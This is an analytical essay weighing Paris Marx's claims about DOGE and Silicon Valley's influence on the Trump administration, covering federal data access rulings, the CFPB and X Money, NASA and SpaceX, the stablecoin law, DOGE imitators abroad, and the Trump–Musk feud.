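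Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, denied in June 2025 that the company was surveilling Americans. That denial can be true even if Palantir's customers use its software to find people. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, a customer since 2011, uses a map-based tool to pick targets for arrest. The tool draws on data from the health department and other agencies not involved in policing, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Repression as a service*. The foundation is a campaigning group and a fierce critic of the programme. Its account supports the fear that immigration officers can search records people gave for other purposes, but it does not show that a single master database of all Americans exists.

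LPE Project's *The Right Understands That All Governance Is Data Governance* argues that joined data systems give officials great power even if the claims made for AI are dubious, because these systems make it easier to act and leave fewer people in a position to object. Marx could therefore be right to dismiss much of the talk about AI and still have good reason to worry about access to government data.

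### The government's defence

Musk told Fox News in 2025 that government databases "don't talk to each other", and that this was the biggest opening for fraud. The claim has some merit, because an agency that cannot check its payments against another agency's death records may keep paying people who have died. Government lawyers also said that DOGE needed the records to modernise old systems.

The modernisation argument failed in the case about the Office of Personnel Management. On 20 October 2026 Judge Denise Cote ruled that the office had broken the Privacy Act twice, by disclosing records to DOGE and by failing to protect them. Earlier modernisation projects had not needed such data, and she found no support for the claim that DOGE was given access for modernisation. The government's lawyers hardly defended the access as legal, and argued mainly that later events had made the case moot.

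The ruling covers one agency. Trujillo (2026) notes in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* that Cote has not yet chosen a remedy. Trujillo works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group on the plaintiffs' side. The plaintiffs want DOGE staff to delete any copies of the data they still have, according to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026).

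The fraud argument is stronger, since finding fraud can require comparing named people's records across databases. But it does not explain why Social Security staff would send files through an unapproved server or sign an agreement with a group trying to overturn elections.

### Federal data and Musk's own AI

Musk also owns xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, so some critics feared that DOGE would give the company government records for training. None of the audit findings, admissions and rulings described above shows that this happened. The January filing, the fullest official account of what DOGE staff did with Social Security data, does not mention AI training. The March whistleblower's complaint is about a former engineer and his employer and does not establish that anyone trained a model.

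The fear is unproved, but the evidence the government has produced does not rule it out. Social Security does not know what its DOGE team put on Cloudflare, and GAO could not trace the full extent of DOGE's access at six other agencies. Showing that Grok was trained on federal records would require evidence that the data went to xAI, such as server logs or testimony from people who handled it. Hollander's order lets the plaintiffs look for such evidence, at least for Social Security.

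## What Marx said Silicon Valley wanted from DOGE

Marx thought technology companies wanted weaker regulators and more government business from DOGE. In April 2025 he told Democracy Now! that the cuts would leave a government "much more beneficial to Elon Musk". He pointed to the spread of Musk's Starlink satellite internet service through federal agencies and the gutting of regulators who had been looking into Musk's companies.

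Marx had explained the theory behind this in February, when he agreed with Alvarez on The Real News Network about a "capitalist coup". Alvarez also asked whether the industry was trying to make society depend on its AI and on cryptocurrency. Marx said such a project was not unique, because powerful business interests had always shaped American policy. He gave the example of the car and oil companies in *Road to Nowhere* that had promoted car-dependent suburbs.

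The comparison makes "coup" seem too strong a word, because a coup is a seizure of power by people acting together, whereas the car and oil companies needed only to profit from the same kind of suburb and push for it. On this reading, Marx's theory requires that the industry's main companies wanted roughly the same things from the government and that DOGE or the wider administration provided them, but it doesn't require a secret plan.

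### Why the industry turned to Trump

Marx told Nguyen that Silicon Valley had "deep conservative roots", because it grew out of military spending during the Second World War and the Cold War. Companies later adapted some military technology for consumers, and the press helped give them a progressive image. Journalists often described the industry's support for Trump as a sudden conversion from liberalism.

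The military history is sound, although Marx got a detail wrong when he told Real News viewers that the first microprocessors went into missiles. The missiles of the 1960s used simpler integrated circuits, and Intel designed its first microprocessor for a Japanese calculator maker. The history is also a poor guide to the industry's politics, since Democratic presidents paid for much of the Cold War build-up. The Gulf Today opinion piece *Can Democrats and Big Tech get back together* (2025) describes the industry's old alliance with the Democrats as real and based on the open markets and progressive taxes that Bill Clinton and Barack Obama favoured.

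Marx attributed the change to President Biden's investigations into monopolies and labour practices, which had put technology billionaires on the defensive. He said Musk also resented that the Biden administration, while promoting electric cars, praised General Motors over Tesla, partly because Tesla's workers had no union. According to Marx, many of the industry's leaders first backed other Republicans and moved to Trump once he was sure to win the nomination.

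Gulf Today also blames Biden's regulators for the break. But the federal monopoly cases against Google and Facebook both began under Trump in 2020, and his second administration took the Facebook case to trial in April 2025. Executives who hoped he would end such cases were therefore taking a risk.

Grievances over regulation also don't fully explain Musk's shift to Trump. He has said that he voted for Hillary Clinton in 2016 and Biden in 2020, and he then spent nearly $300 million backing Trump in 2024, according to MPR News (2025). *The shifting politics of Big Tech* (Walker, 2026), a review of a book on this shift by the journalist Jacob Silverman, lists culture-war resentment and hopes for cryptocurrency among the causes. Marx allowed for culture-war resentment when he said that the industry, and Musk especially, had embraced right-wing conspiracy theories.

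### An older plan with a new label

Marx traced DOGE's programme to Project 2025, not to the tech industry. He thought the industry helped by making the programme look like "modernizing the government rather than taking it apart".

Parts of the record fit this closely. Project 2025 called for abolishing the CFPB and the Education Department, and DOGE targeted both. Vought, the budget director, wrote the plan's chapter on the Executive Office of the President and also became acting head of the CFPB. Foreign aid fits less well. Project 2025 proposed shrinking and redirecting the US Agency for International Development, but the administration nearly eliminated it, so DOGE was more than a new label for the plan, at least in that case.

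### Marx's examples and what happened next

Marx gave three reasons why technology billionaires would want the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gone. Musk was planning to move his social network, X, into payments. As Marx understood it, the bureau had looked into Tesla. The investor Marc Andreessen blamed the bureau for banks' refusal to serve cryptocurrency businesses, an accusation Marx thought was probably false.

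In November 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) finalised a rule that let it supervise large payment apps, and six days later Musk posted "Delete CFPB". X announced a payments partnership with Visa on 28 January 2025, and DOGE staff arrived at the bureau about ten days later. *Senate Greenlights Elon Musk's Dangerous Payments Ploy* (Demand Progress, 2025) treats this sequence as damning. The sequence shows that Musk had a conflict of interest, and it suggests but doesn't prove that he acted because of it.

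Congress then repealed the payments rule, which would have covered seven companies, including Apple, Google, PayPal and Venmo, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress Repeals Rule That Would Have Subjected Large, Nonbank Digital Wallet* (2025). X was not one of them, so the repeal immediately helped the companies X was about to compete with. This fits Marx's theory about the industry better than a theory about Musk alone. Fortune (2025) called the Senate vote a key win for Silicon Valley's trade groups. The sponsor, Senator Pete Ricketts, argued that state and federal bodies already regulated payment apps, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Senate adopts CRA resolution to nullify rule subjecting large cash apps* (2025).

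The bureau survived, though the administration first tried to remove up to 90 percent of its staff and later proposed cutting about two-thirds. A federal appeals court blocked the second plan on 19 June 2026, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026). In July a judge approved an agreement between the bureau and its union that paused the layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director, as Berry reported in *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed* (2026).

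X Money opened later that month to invited, paying members of X. It offers a Visa debit card and relies on Cross River Bank for banking services, according to the Associated Press' *Elon Musk launches invite-only X Money with a Visa debit card* (2026). Events have partly supported Marx's account. Musk entered the payments business while the regulator was weaker, but the administration has not managed to close the agency, and Musk's motive remains unproved.

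Marx expected DOGE to reshape NASA around SpaceX. He thought this could include cancelling the Space Launch System, the Moon rocket for which Boeing is a main contractor. In May 2025 the White House asked Congress to retire the rocket after its third flight. Congress instead provided about $4 billion that July for rockets for the fourth and fifth flights, and in April 2026 the system carried astronauts around the Moon.

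Musk's influence over who ran NASA was also uneven. Trump nominated Jared Isaacman, a billionaire who had flown to space twice with SpaceX, but withdrew the nomination as Musk was leaving Washington. Trump nominated him again in November 2025, and the Senate confirmed him the next month. Marx correctly predicted what the White House wanted, but not what Congress would accept.

Marx also worried that the country was coming to depend on SpaceX. An example came within four months, in June 2025, when Trump threatened Musk's government contracts and Musk responded that he would retire the Dragon capsule, then the only American spacecraft regularly taking crews to the space station. Musk soon took this back, and Trump did not carry out his threat.

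Marx had heard a Palantir executive argue that the Pentagon needed more competition among weapons makers. He took this as a bid by Palantir and Anduril, a maker of military drones, for money that went to older contractors. In August 2025 Palantir signed an agreement that lets the Army buy up to $10 billion of its software and services over ten years, though the agreement replaced dozens of existing contracts.

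The newer companies were already winning some contracts over the older ones before DOGE. In April 2024, under Biden, the Air Force chose Anduril over Boeing and Lockheed Martin to develop a drone that would fly alongside fighter jets. Trump's Pentagon has also kept buying from the older companies, and in March 2025 it gave Boeing the contract for its next fighter. Marx identified a real change in military buying, but there is little evidence that DOGE caused it.

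A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Marx noted that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had made a stablecoin law his first big priority. Marx expected the law to make the industry look legitimate and its products easier to sell. On 18 July 2025, Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which created a federal licensing system for issuers and required them to hold reserves.

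This forecast came true, but it was an easy one because Sacks had already announced the aim. The law was unrelated to DOGE, and about a hundred House Democrats voted for it. Its passage supports Marx's claim about the industry's influence, but the industry exerted that influence through ordinary lobbying of both parties.

Marx based his warning about Medicare and Social Security on a suggestion by Musk. The budget law of July 2025 did not cut Social Security's retirement benefits and made only small changes to Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans. Its deepest health spending cuts were to Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, which stood to lose roughly $900 billion over ten years.

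Marx's warning has not come true as a forecast about benefits. The Social Security Administration did plan in early 2025 to cut its staff from 57,000 to 50,000, which can make benefits harder to obtain even if everyone remains entitled to the same amount. The Medicaid cuts also fit Marx's broader charge of austerity, though Congress made them and he had named a different programme.

### Copies of DOGE abroad

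Marx told Democracy Now! that the export of DOGE was "a serious worry", and most of his evidence came from Canada. In a piece first published by the *Toronto Star* and reprinted in Disconnect, he described the proposals of Build Canada, which launched in February 2025. They included laying off more than 100,000 federal employees, restricting refugees and using AI in public services. A related website, Canada Spends, copied DOGE by publishing items of government spending.

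Marx also told Democracy Now! that a senior public policy executive from Amazon had spoken at the Canadian conservatives' conference. He said the executive explained how cloud services could gather data on government to help decide which programmes to eliminate. Marx did not name or quote the executive. If his account is accurate, it shows that Amazon was looking for a customer, but it is weak evidence that Amazon supported the cuts.

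The Conservatives lost the election of 28 April 2025, and Mark Carney's Liberals formed a minority government. Marx did not expect a Liberal win to settle the matter. Eleven days before the vote, he had written that Carney might suit the technology executives well enough, since Carney had sat on the board of the payments company Stripe and talked about using AI to make the public service more efficient. In a later article quoted by Pixel Envy's *Canada’s Tech Executives Are Not Scared of Mark Carney*, Marx warned of policies "justified in the name of efficiency and innovation" that would serve as cover for austerity.

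Marx was right that others would try to copy DOGE. Carney planned in his November 2025 budget to shrink Canada's federal public service to about 330,000 people by 2028–29, some 40,000 below its recent peak. His cuts are slower and more orderly than DOGE's, and he put them through Parliament. In Britain, the right-wing party Reform UK copied DOGE openly, sending a team of the same name into Kent County Council in June 2025, a month after winning control there. None of these efforts has given a businessman anything like Musk's power over a national government.

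### Independence from American technology

Marx proposed that other countries stop relying on American technology companies. He told Nguyen that governments should set clear rules for online shops and social networks, fine companies that broke them, and ban those that still refused to comply. He also wanted them to publicly fund alternatives built on open protocols (technical standards that anyone can use) and federated systems, in which separately run services can exchange messages. He wanted countries to do this together.

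Events in Canada soon showed why independence would be hard. The country had passed a 3 percent tax on the revenue that large technology companies earned from Canadian users. In late June 2025, Trump told Carney to drop the tax or lose the trade talks. The day before the first payments were due, Canada announced that it would rescind the tax. Marx wrote in Disconnect that Carney had "folded under the pressure". The episode strengthens Marx's case for independence, since it shows Washington using trade to protect its technology companies. But his proposed fines and bans would invite the same kind of threats that led Canada to give up the tax.

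Domestic alternatives also carry a risk, because many of the people best placed to build them in Canada are the executives whose politics Marx opposes. Pixel Envy also opposes replacing one set of oligarchs with another, but argues that Canada should still encourage its own technology businesses. Marx prefers publicly supported open systems, which would partly address the risk, but he did not say what they would cost or how they would attract users.

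### Other explanations for DOGE

One rival explanation is that the conservative movement was the main force behind DOGE and used Musk only temporarily. Reboot's *Macrodoses 8*, published after Musk fell out with Trump, argues that conservatives had always wanted to hollow out the administrative state and would keep DOGE going without him. The CFPB is good evidence for this. Vought ordered its staff to stop work in February 2025, and government lawyers were still fighting to shrink it more than a year after Musk left. In October 2025 Vought also used a government shutdown to start laying off about 4,000 federal workers, but Congress reversed the layoffs.

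Marx can accept most of this, because he said the programme was older than DOGE. The disagreement is over how much the industry mattered. If Vought would have made the same cuts anyway, then Silicon Valley supplied publicity and staff and took what benefits it could. Musk probably affected the speed of the cuts and the choice of targets, as the destruction of the aid agency suggests.

Musk may instead have acted more on his beliefs than on his business interests. Gil Duran, a critic of the technology right, writes in The Nerd Reich's *Elon Musk’s War With White House Tests MAGA-Tech Pact* that Curtis Yarvin's ideas "clearly inspired DOGE". Yarvin is a blogger who rejects democracy and who in 2012 proposed a purge called "Retire All Government Employees". DOGE does resemble that proposal, but a shared hostility to civil servants doesn't prove that Musk got it from Yarvin, and Duran notes that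 Project 2025 also contained a purge. Marx also took Musk's beliefs seriously, citing his remark that empathy is one of humanity's great weaknesses.

Beliefs and interests are hard to separate here because the same actions usually served both. A Senate report that Democracy Now! cited in April 2025 found that Musk's businesses had faced up to 65 actions from 11 federal agencies and might avoid more than $2 billion in liability. Democrats wrote the report, and the figure is an estimate of what Musk stood to lose, not what DOGE saved him. Someone who disliked regulators on principle would also have welcomed his businesses avoiding that liability.

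Musk may also have sincerely wanted an efficient government. The best evidence is that he attacked Trump's budget bill for increasing the deficit, when silence would have been safer for his companies. Feldmann (2025), in *Elon, we hardly knew ye*, reported his disappointment with the bill as he left. But someone who cared mainly about efficiency would have used the auditors' existing work and kept accurate accounts of the savings, and DOGE did neither. Musk's concern about the deficit may still have been real, and it is compatible with austerity, which many people support because they think governments spend too much.

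### The splits between Trump and the industry

The alliance was under strain well before it broke. Tariffs raised costs for companies that make or buy hardware abroad, and Musk opposed them. Technology companies wanted visas for skilled workers, while much of Trump's base wanted less immigration. Marx called such differences "minor disagreements" in the spring of 2025, but the one over visas was more serious than he thought. That September, Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for the H-1B visa, which the industry uses heavily.

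Trump and Musk's quarrel became public on 5 June 2025. Musk had called the budget bill a "disgusting abomination", and now claimed that Trump would have lost the election without him. He apologised within a week, resumed his attacks at the end of the month and announced a new political party. They reunited at a memorial service on 21 September, according to the encyclopaedia article *Trump–Musk feud*.

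Mounk, in *The End of Silicon Politics*, argues that Musk had hoped to remake the government to fit Silicon Valley's values, and that the break showed he had failed. If Marx, in agreeing with Alvarez, meant that technology billionaires had taken over the state, the break is strong evidence against that claim. Musk was the richest and most prominent of them, yet he could not stop Congress from passing a bill he hated, which ended the tax credit for buyers of electric cars, including Teslas.

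The quarrel is weaker evidence against the claim that the industry as a whole was getting much of what it wanted. Duran, on the left, wrote in June 2025 that the industry's main goals were still on track. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, also reported that ties between technology companies and the administration had continued. The stablecoin law passed six weeks after the quarrel began. Marx revised his view that summer, writing in Disconnect that the relationship "isn't as wonderful as some tech executives once hoped" but that the two sides still agreed on fighting foreign taxes and regulation.

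This revised version is easier to defend but harder to test. If Marx counts each of the industry's gains as evidence of its power and each loss as a minor disagreement, no outcome could contradict him. It would help to treat the industry as several groups with different interests. Cryptocurrency firms got the law they wanted, and military software companies won larger contracts. Hardware makers paid the tariffs, and Tesla lost a subsidy even though its chief executive had spent months working with Trump.
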